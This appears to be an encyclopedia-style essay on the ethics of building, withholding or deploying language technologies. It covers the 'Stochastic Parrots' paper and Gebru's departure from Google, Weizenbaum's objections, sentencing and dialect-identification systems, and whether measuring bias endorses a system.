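# Whether language technologies should exist at all: the critique of large-scale language processing and the ethics of not deploying systems

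## What it means to ask whether a language system should exist

Language technology is software that processes or produces human language, such as translation programs, speech recognition, spam filters and chatbots. The research field behind it is called natural language processing, or NLP. Most ethical writing about such software concerns how well it works and for whom, such as whether a speech recogniser makes more mistakes with one accent than with another. A smaller literature concerns the prior question of whether anyone should build or use it at all. In the best-known contribution, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) asked whether the kind of model now at the core of every major chatbot had grown too big.

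People who argue about whether a language system should exist often mean different things. One person may mean a single product and another the whole field, and "no" can mean "never" or only "not until it works". Telling these positions apart takes some knowledge of how a language system comes about.

### From a task to a system in use

Since the 1960s, NLP researchers have studied how computers might handle human languages. *Language Models*, a guide for lay readers (Serrano, Brumbaugh and Smith, 2023), explains that the work usually starts with a broad ambition, such as translating text from one language into another. This is too vague to build or measure, so researchers narrow it to a task, which consists of example inputs with the desired outputs and a way of scoring how close a system comes. Examples include predicting a film review's star rating from its wording and translating parliamentary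 debate between English and French, for which the Canadian Parliament's bilingual proceedings supply the examples.

Doubts about building a system can arise at this stage. Serrano and colleagues imagine a program that reads recommendation letters for university applicants and scores the writer's enthusiasm. The task looks like the film-review task, but a team could learn before writing any code that the letters are private, that the real ones on the open web probably should not be there, and that readers on admissions committees disagree about what a letter conveys.

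If the team goes ahead, it will almost certainly use machine learning, in which engineers write a program with adjustable numbers called parameters. The guide's simplest example is a spam filter with one parameter. The program counts the rude words in an email and discards the message if the count passes a threshold, which is the parameter. Modern systems have billions or trillions of parameters, too many to set by hand, so engineers use an automatic procedure called training. It repeatedly compares the system's outputs with the desired ones and shifts each parameter slightly in whichever direction reduces the error.

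A language model is a system trained to predict the next word from the words before it. Ordinary text supplies the training examples without any labelling, because every word in a document already has a context. For decades such models were modest components of other software, such as speech recognisers, which used them to choose among candidate transcripts. Then researchers found, in work that Serrano and colleagues date to 2018, that a model trained first on word prediction made a very good starting point for other language tasks. A large language model, or LLM, is a model of this kind with very many parameters, trained on a vast collection of text. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, which summarises an international scientific assessment, improvements increasingly come from refining trained models for specific tasks.

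None of this work yet gives anyone a system to use. Researchers test on a sample of data and hope that the result holds for other data, whereas a product also has to be fast, easy to use and reasonably safe for people who had no part in the testing. *Do It Right! A Methodology for Successful NLP System Development* (2026), a guide to running NLP projects, therefore starts with the system's purpose and whether that purpose is attainable. It says that a proof of concept may advance understanding even if it has no commercial use, while a commercial system must cope with large and varied collections of documents. Deployment, which means using a built system on people, is a further decision, and often a different organisation makes it. *LLMs in the Real World* (2026), on translation software for emergencies, recommends that a buyer analyse how the software fails before acquiring it and keep checking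 it on real messages afterwards.

A "no" can therefore apply to research, building, deployment or use. In *To Build or Not to Build?*, Chappidi and Singh (2026) distinguish non-development, an organisation's decision not to build a proposed system, from abandonment, a decision to stop building or using one. Of the 91 abandoned AI systems they found in a public incident database, 77 had already been deployed, and about one in twenty ended at the proposal stage. The true share of early refusals is probably much higher, because the database relies on public reports and projects quietly dropped during planning rarely make the news.

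### What should not exist, and for how long

People may object to software that guesses a person's ethnicity from their writing for different reasons. Some object to one system, such as a particular firm's tool that was trained on poor data and is often wrong, and a better tool would resolve their complaint. Others object to the task itself, so greater accuracy would not satisfy them and might make matters worse. Others object to a whole class of models, because a general-purpose LLM will attempt the same guess on request even though nobody built it to do so. A few people reject the whole project of building language technology.

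Evidence against a system, a class of systems, or a task does not necessarily count against the other two. A high error rate counts against a system but not against its task, because the next system may do better. A fault in one system is a reason to reject its class only if the fault comes from something all members share, such as the way engineers collect the training text. An objection to a class applies to every system in it, but it does not apply to the task if there is another way to do it. In many disputes about whether "language AI" should exist, one party seems to be arguing about a class while the other is defending a task.

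"No" can also mean several things. Someone who says "never" must argue that no improvement or safeguard would change the verdict. Someone who says "not yet" has less to prove, only that present conditions are bad enough, but should give some account of what would count as ready. "Not here" limits the objection to a setting, a language or a group of people. For example, because accuracy varies between language pairs, an emergency dispatch centre could sensibly use translation software for Spanish but not for a language the vendor has barely tested. "Withdraw" applies to a system already in service. People may have come to depend on it, so removing it can harm them in ways that never building it would not have. Below, "withholding" means any decision not to build, release or deploy a system, temporarily or permanently. "Refusal" is narrower and means declining on principle to build, use, study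 or supply data to a system.

Automatic speech recognition, which turns speech into text, shows how much the answer can depend on how, where and for whom a system is used. Few people object to the task itself. Bender and colleagues name automatic captions, which open up audio for Deaf and hard of hearing people, among its benefits. But they add that automatic captions may never be good enough to replace human ones, and that Deaf communities in some settings prefer human captions together with a sign language interpreter. So the answer might be "yes" if a university wants to add software captions to an archive of lectures that had none, but "not here" if it wants to dismiss its human captioners to save money. For speakers of a dialect that the software handles badly, the answer may be "not yet". If a government runs the program over a million private phone calls, the objection is to the use,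 and would remain even if the software were perfectly accurate.

The class of models is a separate issue, because a speech recogniser contains a language model. Bender and colleagues reported that the largest models of 2021 were mostly too big and too slow for near real-time transcription, and they argued that bigger models were not the only route to better captions. If large models did prove critical, they proposed treating them as a dual-use problem, where the same component does good in one role and harm in another. The field would keep the model for transcription and look for ways to limit the harm of synthetic text, which is text generated by a model, perhaps through detectable watermarks or regulation. So one can consistently accept speech recognition and oppose LLMs, or accept an LLM inside a captioning system and oppose using one to write text. But one cannot reject all language technology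 and keep the captions, and a defender of LLMs who cites captions has to show that captions need LLMs.

### The question before 2021

Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote an early chatbot in the 1960s, argued in the 1970s that computers should not do some jobs, however well they do them. The point later appeared as advice on method in human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers and how to design for them. *When the Implication Is Not to Design (Technology)* (Baumer and Silberman, 2011) argued that the field should value "the implication not to design" as much as design implications, the suggestions for what to build that researchers draw from their studies. The paper offered three questions to help researchers recognize when the implication is not to design.

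Baumer and Silberman first asked whether a low-tech or no-tech approach would work as well. When a panel proposed temperature sensors to show gardeners which spots suit tomatoes, they replied that gardeners had worked this out for centuries and that one could ask the neighbours. They next asked whether the technology might do more harm than the situation it addresses. For example, worshippers thought a handheld device for taking notes in church would disturb their "inner stillness". Finally, they asked whether the technology solves a version of the problem that suits computers and leaves the actual problem unaddressed. A carbon calculator can show a driver that a hybrid car emits less, but it cannot compare battery waste with exhaust, and it does little to suggest cycling instead.

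Baumer and Silberman had built systems themselves and did not oppose technology. One of their closing pieces of advice is headed "Don't Stop Building". Their examples are rather easy ones, since pencil, paper and help from neighbours cost little. The no-tech alternative to translation software is a human translator, whom many people cannot afford or find at three in the morning. For much of language technology, then, asking whether a low-tech alternative would do leads to a less comfortable answer.

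By January 2020 the subject had reached the main academic conference on fairness in computing, held that year in Barcelona. Barocas, Biega and colleagues (2020), in *When Not to Design, Build, or Deploy*, announced a session there against a background of proposed moratoria on facial recognition and of protests by technology workers under the slogan #TechWontBuildIt. They thought the question familiar to critical scholars and still poorly articulated for people with a training in machine learning. Their one-page abstract sets out three groups of questions:

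- The first concerns history and scholarship: how can older traditions, such as the philosophy of technology, direct criticism today?
- The next is for practitioners. On what values should someone decide whether a project is acceptable, how should they take account of everyone affected, is intuition enough, and how can they defend the decision before their superiors?
- The last concerns the politics and aftermath of refusal. Who gets to decide, given that the engineer or student who raises the alarm typically has no say? Do campaigners want to reject a technology completely, or to halt it until there are rules? Is it even possible to regulate a technology out of existence?

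The abstract offers no answers and covers technology in general. Later that year, the linguist Rachael Tatman raised the question in NLP with a talk on language systems that Tatman would decline to build.

### "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots"

The 2021 paper began in September 2020, when Timnit Gebru, who co-led a Google team on the ethics of AI, messaged Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, to ask whether she had written anything about the ethics of LLMs. Bender had not, so they decided to write something together. According to UW News' *Large computer language models carry environmental, social risks* (2021), they said they were motivated by the trend towards larger and more influential models. By the paper's figures, the biggest model of early 2021 had more than four thousand times as many parameters as BERT, the Google model that had led the field in 2019.

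The paper reviews existing research on the question "How big is too big?" and contains no new experiments. Its conclusion divides the question into smaller ones: whether ever larger models are inevitable or necessary, whether the field or the public needs them, how to pursue them with less risk if so, and what to do instead if not. Bender and colleagues discuss the energy and money that training consumes, the prejudices in web text that nobody has the means to inspect, and readers' tendency to mistake fluent synthetic text for the words of someone accountable. The "stochastic parrot" of the title is a model that stitches words together by probability, with no reference to meaning.

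They also described a harm to research itself, which is quoted less often. About a quarter of the papers they sampled from three leading NLP conferences since 2018 cited BERT. They argued that work on beating benchmarks with such models took effort away from methods that try to capture meaning, and from smaller, well-chosen datasets that would serve more of the world's languages. This argument concerns a whole class of models, and it holds even if no individual system ever hurts anyone. However, it depends on the neglected directions being good ones, which a survey of risks could not establish.

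Many people first heard of the paper through a dispute at Google, which Simonite (2021) reconstructed in *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru*. The draft had passed Google's internal review and been submitted to a conference. In late November 2020, Megan Kacholia, a vice president, told Gebru to retract it or remove the names of the Google staff. Gebru's manager read her a list of objections, including that the draft painted too bleak a picture. Gebru offered to take her name off if Google disclosed who had reviewed the work and set up a more transparent process. Otherwise, she wrote, she would leave after a transition. She also emailed an internal mailing list, accusing Google of "silencing marginalized voices". Google turned down her terms and ended her employment at once. Gebru said Google had fired her, while Google maintained that she had resigned. Fortune (2020) quoted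 her as saying that a team called Ethical AI was of course going to write about problems in AI.

Jeff Dean, the head of Google AI, told staff that the paper "ignored too much relevant research", including recent work on making models more energy-efficient and less biased, and that the company had received only a day to review it. MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) found that the draft had 128 references and mentioned some of these efforts, but argued that they fell short. Bender said she was "very open" to adding others. Dean may have been right about the gaps, but authors normally fix such gaps in revision, and the conference's reviewers accepted the paper. In February 2021 Google also fired Gebru's co-lead, Margaret Mitchell, who is listed on the published paper as "Shmargaret Shmitchell", citing breaches of its conduct and security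 rules. Simonite could not establish who had wanted the paper stopped, or why. The affair is relevant to the 2020 session's point that people above the researcher usually make the decision, but it is not evidence for or against LLMs.

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" is less harsh than readers who know it through the scandal tend to expect. Its recommendations mostly concern what researchers should do before they start a project. They should first weigh the environmental and financial costs. They should choose their data carefully, budget for documenting it, and collect no more than that budget can cover. They should hold a "pre-mortem", in which a team imagines that its project has failed, works out the possible causes and considers alternatives to the plan. They should also identify the people a system will affect, including those who will never use it, and work out what those people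 value. Bender and colleagues want all this done early because researchers committed to an idea are less likely to drop it when evidence of harm appears. They also ask the field to put effort into research directions other than building larger models.

None of these proposals calls for abolishing language technology. In the introduction, Bender and colleagues hope to avoid some risks "while still reaping the benefits of improvements to language technology". In a footnote, they praise Masakhane, a project that builds machine translation for African languages with the participation of their speakers. They included the passage on captions because they worried that backing off from larger models might disadvantage marginalised people. They did ask the field to back away from "the path of ever larger LMs", which is a direction of development within one class of models.

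Critics called the paper one-sided for listing risks without benefits. In an interview for Tech Brew's *Inside a Hot-Button Research Paper*, Bender answered that plenty of other work already covered the benefits, and that an LLM is not itself an application, so the balance of good and harm depends on what people use it for. This seems a fair defence of a survey. It is less consistent with the advice to back off from larger models, because that advice requires judging the balance before considering any particular use. Bender's best reply is probably that some harms, such as those from the energy used in training and the collection of data, occur before anyone has chosen an application, so somebody has to judge them for LLMs as a class.

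Two passages come closer to a prohibition. The rule on documentation sets no limit on size, but a developer who took it literally could not train on text that nobody has the resources to describe, which in 2021 would have ruled out the largest models. In the conclusion, Bender and colleagues call work on synthetic human behaviour "a bright line in ethical AI development". A bright line is ordinarily one that nobody may cross, but they go on to ask only that researchers understand and model the effects in order to block foreseeable harm. Still, their concern is with the software's purpose, which is to imitate a person believably, and making the model smaller or documenting it better would not remove that concern.

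## Purposes that better performance does not justify

NLP has given little attention to objections to a system's purpose. *Case Study* (2020), which applies a duty-based ethical theory to language systems, objects that "ethics" in NLP "has come to refer primarily to addressing bias".

An argument against a system's purpose can run as follows:

1. Some things are wrong to do to people, and they stay wrong when someone does them accurately and treats every group alike.
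2. Tests of accuracy and fairness measure how well and how evenly a system does its task. They do not measure whether anyone should do the task.
3. So a system with a wrongful task can pass every such test. If people suffer the wrong whenever the task succeeds, a better system does more of it.
4. This particular system has a wrongful task.
5. So nobody should build it.

Hardly anyone would reject the general principle. It is harder to show that a real system's task is wrongful, and that the wrong lies in the software itself and not only in its misuse.

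### Weizenbaum on what computers ought not to do

Weizenbaum made the case in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). In the preface, reprinted in the magazine Computers and People (1976), he wrote that there are "certain tasks which computers ought not be made to do", whether or not they can do them. He had come to this view through ELIZA, a chatbot he wrote between 1964 and 1966. ELIZA replied to typed sentences by following a script of rules, and its best-known script parodied a psychotherapist by turning the patient's statements into questions. To his dismay, some psychiatrists thought the parody could be developed into a treatment. They imagined one computer handling several hundred patients an hour in hospitals that were short of therapists. Weizenbaum had thought it essential that a therapist understand a patient's problem by sharing in the patient's experience of it.

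Taken alone, this is a claim about ability, that a machine without human experience cannot do therapy, however good its replies look. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, reviewed the book and could not see what was wrong with a machine that cured people. Weizenbaum (1976), in *A Response to John McCarthy*, saw no limit in principle to how intelligent a computer might become, and raised an objection that applies even if the machine works. He wrote that lobotomy also "cures" certain disorders, and asked what harm it does to the patient. He feared that treatment by computer would lead patients to regard themselves as objects, and that the resulting picture of what a person is would do serious harm to human culture. However, his fear is a prediction about psychology, and he offered it as a belief, without the evidence that a hospital with a long waiting list could reasonably have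 asked for.

McCarthy also remarked that if nobody should do a task, computers should not do it either, and Weizenbaum agreed. According to Fuchs-Kittowski (2023), Weizenbaum later proposed a minimal rule for computer scientists: "Don't use computers to do what people ought not do". The rule relies on moral judgements that people already make, so it requires no theory of computers. But it does not count against machine therapy, because people may practise therapy. To object to machine therapy, Weizenbaum needed the stronger claim that only humans should do some kinds of permissible work. Lecture slides from the University of St Andrews, *What computers shouldn't do*, report that he included legal cases and battlefield planning in this category, especially because nobody can follow how a large AI program reaches a particular decision.

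Weizenbaum's example from language technology was speech recognition. In a text that Stephen Downes summarises, he rejected applications whose very contemplation should disgust a civilised person, such as connecting an animal's brain to a computer, and applications with irreversible and not entirely foreseeable side effects, among which he included speech recognition. The American defence department was funding the research, and he asked what the research was for. The slides in the University of St Andrews' *And finally …* list his worries that such a system might cost too much even for a large hospital, that the Navy might control ships by voice, and that listening machines might monitor telephones.

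Weizenbaum was right about the sponsor's interest. Turn (1974) wrote *The Use of Speech for Man-Computer Communication* for the defence research agency as part of a study of voice processing for defence requirements. Weizenbaum denied having said that the department funded the work in order to snoop on telephone calls, but he thought governments would use it that way once they had it. He pointed to a newspaper report of August 1975 that the National Security Agency was intercepting virtually all cable, telex and other non-telephone messages leaving the United States and sorting them by computer. He reasoned that telephone calls escaped only because no machine could transcribe them.

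That last point is a good one, because people can owe their privacy to a technical limitation, and researchers who remove the limitation remove the privacy too. Still, Weizenbaum's case depends on a forecast of how people would use the software. That forecast should include the good uses, and he seems to have missed most of them. Speech recognition became cheap enough for ordinary phones, and there would be no automatic captions if researchers had followed his advice. According to Downes, he conceded that his judgements had "no moral force except on myself".

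### A monstrous system that passes the tests

*A Mulching Proposal* (Keyes, Hutson and Durbin, 2019) is a satire in the form of a research paper. A fictional company, Logan-Nolan Industries, turns old people into food. Its software searches social media data for people with few social connections, a vision program picks out those who look older than 60, and drones collect them. The public dislikes the plan, so the company invites Keyes and colleagues to improve it according to fairness, accountability and transparency, three principles popular in the ethics of algorithms.

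They begin with fairness. The software selects 44.6% of white cisgender men (men who are not transgender), but only 11.2% of African-American cisgender women and 1.1% of white non-binary people. The engineers add data on 3,000 more people, mostly from the groups the software had been passing over. Every group's selection rate is then between 41% and 57%, which the authors call far fairer. The rate for white cisgender men is unchanged and every other group's rate has risen, so the audit has made the system more equal without making anyone safer.

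For accountability, the drone gives each person ten seconds to dispute the decision, and a human operator hears the objection. Relatives then have 30 days to appeal, and if they win, the company supplies another elderly person at a discount. For transparency, the drone recites the variables behind the decision and the person's score on each, and a public website lets anyone upload a photograph and try the model.

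The satire refutes the claim that any fair, accountable and transparent system is ethical. One counterexample is enough, even an invented one, because the claim is supposed to hold for every system. A defender of the principles might object that the consultants' scheme isn't really accountable. Keyes and colleagues define an accountable system as one that is answerable to the people subject to it, and ten seconds with a drone does not meet that definition. But a generous appeals process would not make the scheme ethical. Appeals let people argue that the software has misjudged their age or usefulness, so an old person with few friends whom it has classified correctly would have no grounds for appeal.

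The satire leaves open whether any ordinary system is like this. Readers need no argument that killing people for food is wrong, whereas most disputed software has some benefit that a sensible person could defend. The paper gives no method for telling a mulching machine from a flawed but worthwhile program. It also doesn't show that the tests are useless. If a captioning program makes twice as many mistakes with one accent as with another, that is a fault somebody has to measure.

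*Slurry-as-a-Service* (Hong, Eiger and colleagues, 2026), a sequel by some of the same people, mocks a narrower target, research on "pluralistic alignment", which tries to make LLMs reflect the values of different communities. Its invented company surveys 32 communities and scores its model by how closely the mulching rate in each community matches the rate that community prefers. One resident is pleased to "get a say in how the AI decides to kill". Residents may choose between AI systems but may not choose to have none, and the company says it never wants its model to learn a community's opposition to mulching. Much of the ridicule would therefore not apply to a method that let communities refuse the system. In a footnote, Hong and colleagues say that they do not consider all alignment work evil. They argue that treating values as a technical problem may not be enough if it lets harmful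 systems pass.

### Predicting prison terms

In *Charge-Based Prison Term Prediction with Deep Gating Network*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2019) built a system that predicts how long a court will imprison someone. They collected 238,749 criminal cases, covering 157 kinds of charge, from the published records of the Supreme People's Court of China. The system takes the prosecution's description of the facts and a list of charges, and returns a term of up to 240 months for each charge.

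A long case description may mix several crimes, so the program reads it once for each charge. Each of the program's layers has a "gate" that multiplies every feature of the text by a number between zero and one that depends on the charge, so that details irrelevant to that charge have less effect. To estimate the total sentence, the program averages the longest single term and the sum of all the terms, up to 240 months. In one case from the dataset, a man got into a fight in a bar and later bit a police officer, and the court gave him 12 months on each of two charges. If the program predicted both terms correctly, it would estimate a total of 18 months, halfway between 12 and 24.

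The program did better than every system Chen and colleagues compared it with. It predicted the exact term for 9% of individual charges and came within 20% of it for 43%. For total sentences, 40% of its predictions were within 20% of the actual sentence. In 100 examples the team examined, it did poorly on gang cases, rare circumstances such as excessive self-defence, and cases where the prosecution's account left out facts such as a recent earlier offence. The team warned that the program might learn past discrimination and that judges might rely on it too heavily. They recommended using it only as an "anonymous checker" when other judges review a sentence.

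Leins, Lau and Baldwin (2020), in *Give Me Convenience and Give Her Death*, asked whether the conference should have published this work. Much of their criticism concerns the data. The dataset omits first names but keeps surnames and other names, which could identify some defendants. The criticized paper mentions no ethical review. If a court later annulled a conviction, the dataset would still imply that the person was guilty. A careful team could correct these serious faults, but its system would still predict defendants' sentences.

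Leins and colleagues object to the purpose more briefly, writing that the model's primary use troubles them more than its possible misuse. They ask how much weight a judge should give the model even if it only advised a court. They call it "arguable" that algorithms should have no part in decisions about a person's freedom. They also cite an old warning by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum that people like to blame the computer, while software developers dislike being held responsible.

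They do not develop the argument, but it could start from a court's duty to give defendants a decision about their own case, with reasons they can dispute. The fact that courts have usually given three years for similar offences is not a reason of that kind, even if it perfectly predicts the sentence.

 

However, judges already consult earlier sentences for the sake of consistency, and a program that only prompts a second look still leaves them to give the reasons for the sentence. The argument about purpose is therefore much weaker against the checker that Chen and colleagues proposed than against automatic sentencing. But a higher accuracy score is not evidence of a better checker. The checker is useful only when it disagrees with a judge who was wrong, and the score counts every disagreement with the judge as the program's mistake. A program with a perfect score on past cases would have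 repeated every unjust sentence among them.

Evidence that a system is fair may likewise fail to justify its purpose. *Interpreting Criminal Charge Prediction and Its Algorithmic Bias* (2021) describes a program that predicts a person's future criminal charges. In response to concerns about bias, the paper reports that earlier charges were essential to the prediction, while race and age were "minimally useful". But a charge is only an accusation, and if the police accuse one group more readily, a record of charges will reflect that. Even removing this bias would not settle whether the state should keep forecasts of whom it will accuse next.

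### Sorting people by their language

In July 2020 Tatman (2020), in *What I Won't Build*, told an NLP workshop that reducing differences in accuracy between groups matters less than asking "should this be built at all". Tatman, who then worked for a company that makes chatbot software, listed three kinds of system to refuse:

- Surveillance technology, such as a tool in the budget of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement that searches bulk email for keywords.
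- Deceptive technology, such as a program that writes reader comments under news articles.
- "Social category detectors", which infer a person's social group when the person has not volunteered it. Published examples guess the ethnicity or politics of Twitter users, and one of the papers on the slide was Tatman's own.

A team can build a category detector by accident. Suppose an employer wants software to sort job applicants into good and poor communicators from their written answers. Word choice and grammar vary with region, age, class and ethnicity. Some Americans say "lightning bug" where others say "firefly", and some say a car "needs washed". If the examples of good communicators come mostly from one group, the program may learn to recognise that group. The team will not notice unless it tests the program on each group separately. Tatman advises developers to test this way, consult a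 sociolinguist who knows the users, and give the program selected features instead of raw text.

These remedies improve performance, and they suit the accidental detector because its makers never wanted to detect anyone's group. They do nothing about a program built to do so. Bender (2020), in *A Typology of Ethical Risks in Language Technology*, notes that describing a dataset carefully can reveal whose language is missing but probably will not help with the privacy problem of classifying people's identities. One of the harms Bender lists is a classifier that outs people based on how they write, and a more accurate classifier would out more of them.

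Tatman offers five questions for deciding about other systems: who benefits from the system, who could be harmed by it, whether users can choose not to interact with it, whether it enforces or worsens systemic inequalities, and whether it betters the world and deserves one's limited time. The slides do not explain how weighing these questions leads to the outright exclusions on the list. Tatman presents the list as a personal one, so it needs less justification than a rule for everybody would. The question about opting out should also cover people who don't use the system, since most people whom a category detector classifies never use it.

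Bender discussed a 2020 German research contest in which teams had to predict college applicants' "intellectual ability" from their writing. The organisers had ranked the applicants by combining school grades with IQ scores, and the programs had to reproduce that ranking. Bender denied that the ranking represented intellectual ability and that the texts held enough information to predict it. Both objections concern whether the task works, rather than whether its purpose is acceptable. Bender also asked who might be harmed if the technology worked as intended, and only an answer to that question supports the argument that better performance would not justify the purpose. One answer might be an applicant who agreed to send a college some writing but never agreed to an intelligence test.

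Asylum offices use this kind of inference. Some governments have long asked language analysts to judge from a recording whether an applicant speaks like someone from the country they claim to come from. In 2017 Germany's Federal Office for Migration and Refugees began using software to help with this. The applicant describes a picture aloud, and the program estimates how likely the speech is to belong to various dialects. The office was still using it in 2022. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 classifies software that helps officials examine asylum claims as high-risk, which means it regulates such software but does not ban it.

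A wrong result could help send an asylum seeker back to danger, so accuracy matters. But even perfect dialect recognition would not establish where a person comes from, because dialects cross borders and families in exile pass on their speech. The purpose is harder to condemn. Anyone who accepts asylum law accepts that officials must sometimes find out an applicant's origin, and a recording may help a person who has lost their papers. Someone who thinks the test is wrong in itself should also object when human analysts do it. A more defensible position is that officials should never treat the program's estimate as proof.

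### The same inference in other hands

Identifying a dialect can also protect the people who speak it. Bender's slides mention systems that monitor social media for signs of disease, which fail a community when language-identification software does not recognise how its members write. The inference is close to the one in the asylum interview, but a health agency needs only to know what is happening in an area and makes no decision against any speaker. Tatman's own advice to test each group separately requires knowing which group each speaker belongs to. If speakers state their own group, this does not conflict with the list. When the writers of an old collection of texts cannot be asked, a researcher may have to infer their group, and a strict ban on category detectors would prevent the test.

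Leins and colleagues draw a similar contrast in law. They consider software that predicts whether a court will find a human rights violation "more clearly aligned with 'social good'" than software that predicts prison terms, though they add that what counts as social good is still open. Both programs predict court decisions, so an objection to only the second has to specify whom the prediction concerns and what someone will do with it. Those details are easier to specify for a tool built for one customer than for an LLM.

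It also invites the reply that the institution is at fault, not the software. A keyword search of bulk email is ordinary office technology, and a law firm might use the same program on documents the other side has handed over. This reply is a fair defense of someone who writes a general search tool, but a much weaker defense of a developer who adapts the tool for an immigration agency and knows what the agency will do with it. It also doesn't answer Weizenbaum's point about telephones. An institution may have lacked only the staff to do something it had wanted to do for years, and the software then makes it possible.

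A ban on a task could also stop research that exposes its misuse. Tatman's paper on Twitter reported that features other than words reveal a writer's politics, which matters to anyone who relies on careful wording to keep their politics private. Researchers in the United States and Australia have analysed court decisions to see whether a defendant's race or the time of day affects the outcome, while France, as Leins and colleagues note, has made it a crime to analyse judges' decisions by algorithm. A critic of sentencing software should want the American and Australian studies to continue. Exempting research from a ban would allow that, but researchers publish their materials, which others could use to build the banned systems. Chen and colleagues put their dataset online, where a company that wants to sell sentence predictions can download it as easily as a scholar studying unfair sentences.

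## Whether measuring a system's bias endorses the system

Researchers who worry about a language system's effects often test it for bias, checking whether it treats or portrays social groups differently. Some critics suspect that by doing so, researchers accept, without intending to, that the system will stay in use. If they are right, a researcher who thinks a system should not exist should not audit it.

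### What the bias papers measured

The suspicion that measuring a system's bias endorses the system draws on a criticism in *Language (Technology) is Power*, in which Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020) surveyed 146 papers on bias in NLP. They searched the field's main archive for papers released before May 2020 with the keywords "bias" or "fairness", and found more among the papers that these cited or that cited them. They excluded work on speech. For each paper, they recorded the harm the researchers gave as their reason for the work and, separately, the harm their technique could measure or reduce.

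The survey distinguishes allocational harm, where a system unfairly distributes resources or opportunities, such as loans or jobs, from representational harm, where it demeans, stereotypes or erases a group. Thirty papers gave allocational harm as a motive, but only four included a technique for measuring or reducing it. Some researchers found stereotypes inside a model and imagined how they would affect the sorting of job applications, but never measured this. About a third of the papers showed no apparent ethical concern and often treated bias as a performance problem.

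Bhandari (2025), in *On The Conceptualization and Societal Impact of Cross-Cultural Bias*, similarly reviewed 20 papers from 2025. Fifteen defined bias concretely, and nine gave clear reasons for calling it wrong. Bhandari picked the papers for relevance and covered only cultural bias, so the figures can't show whether the field has improved.

In one sentence of their 2020 survey, Blodgett and colleagues report other scholars' criticism that fairness techniques proposing small technical repairs, such as collecting new data or training a better model, preserve technologists' power over the communities they affect. According to these critics, the techniques do so by assuming that "automated systems should continue to exist" and by leaving decisions about development and deployment to technologists. The criticism is about repair, and Blodgett and colleagues did not claim that measuring bias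 endorses a system. They recommended ways to improve work on bias and did not call for less of it.

### From repair to endorsement

To get from the charge to the stronger claim, a critic has to add some steps:

1. A researcher who proposes a technical repair to a system assumes that the system should continue to exist.
2. Measuring a system's bias is the first stage of repairing it.
3. So a researcher who measures a system's bias assumes that the system should continue to exist.
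4. Anyone who publishes work resting on that assumption expresses the judgement that the system is acceptable.
5. So measuring a system's bias endorses the system.

Premise 1 is doubtful. An engineer who fixes the brakes on a city's buses may still think the city should have built a tramway. The engineer only has to expect the buses to keep running, and can expect that without approving of them.

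Premise 2 fails when a researcher offers the measurement as evidence against deployment. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, mentions that Amazon scrapped a program for screening job applications after learning that it had a gender bias. In that case, the measurement helped to end the project. An audit can also be meant to inform the decision whether to deploy, and then the auditor has not assumed that deployment is acceptable. *Aequitas* (2018), which presents a software toolkit for bias audits, lists "deployment or not" among the decisions that its reports should inform. *Do Prevalent Bias Metrics Capture Allocational Harms from LLMs?* (2024) says the goal of an audit is to determine whether a model is acceptable to deploy.

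The critic can still reasonably reply that opposing a system because it fails Black speakers invites the vendor to come back with a version that doesn't, and listeners may conclude that equal performance was the only condition for accepting it. COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, raises the same problem. Journalists at ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, it had flagged Black people as high-risk nearly twice as often as white people. Narayanan asks whether using COMPAS would have been just if they had found no disparity. People were already arguing about whether a state may lock someone up for a crime not yet committed, and that argument doesn't depend on the disparity. So a researcher who objects to a system's purpose should state that objection separately and present the disparity as a further fault.

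Premise 4 fails to distinguish between asserting approval of a system, implying approval, and causing other people to accept the system. A researcher asserts approval by writing that a system is fit for use. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026) come close to this in *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* when they call one speech recogniser "the strongest overall candidate for fair deployment".

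A report can imply approval simply by omitting a warning that readers expect. If a surveyor's report on a house lists three cracked tiles and nothing else, the buyer will assume that the walls are sound. Similarly, an audit in the mulching satire that discusses only who gets mulched implies that mulching is acceptable. The researcher can remove this implication by adding a sentence that disclaims it.

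Whatever researchers write, an official may still read that a gap is small and buy the system. Researchers endorse a system when they assert or imply approval of it, but not merely by causing others to accept it, although they can be responsible for what they cause. Some researchers who publish bias measurements therefore do endorse the system, depending on what they write around the measurements, but measuring bias is not in itself an endorsement.

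### Disclaimers and sales brochures

Some papers that measure bias warn about the limits of their measurements. In their ethics statement, Ginjala and colleagues call their fairness metrics "imperfect proxies for harm" and note that a small gap between groups can hide poor performance for all of them. Scott, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems*, describe their results as a snapshot because companies keep updating their products. Van der Wal, Bachmann and colleagues (2022), in *Undesirable Biases in NLP*, warn that a poor test that shows little bias could create "a false sense of security".

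These warnings limit what a good score shows, but a paper can include them without staying neutral on whether the system should exist. Ginjala and colleagues' ethics statement gives the study's aim as "to inform fairer deployment", which takes some deployment for granted. Bhandari proposes that bias papers include an impact statement on whom a technology will affect, how it will affect them and whether the effect is good or bad. This would bring in harms other than gaps between groups, but it too could leave the system's existence unquestioned.

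Researchers' disclaimers about a bias score have less effect once a company advertises the score, because customers read the advertising, which need not repeat the disclaimers. Narayanan says that passing a bias audit is a selling point for vendors of hiring software, but knows of no vendor that has let outsiders check whether its product predicts job performance. One program that rated video interviews gave the same video a much higher score after testers digitally added a bookshelf to the background. If a bookshelf raised scores equally in every group, the program could pass a bias audit.

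A clear disclaimer is enough to answer the accusation of endorsement, but the researchers may still share responsibility for the sale, depending on what they could foresee and how easily they could have prevented it. A university team that finds its published test quoted out of context has done little wrong, especially if it objects in public. An auditor paid by the vendor can guess how the result will be used, and could turn down the job or require any advertisement to give each group's error rate and list what the audit did not examine. An auditor who issues a certificate marked "passed" has probably expressed approval, even if the small print includes a disclaimer.

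### Speech recognition before and after the gap closes

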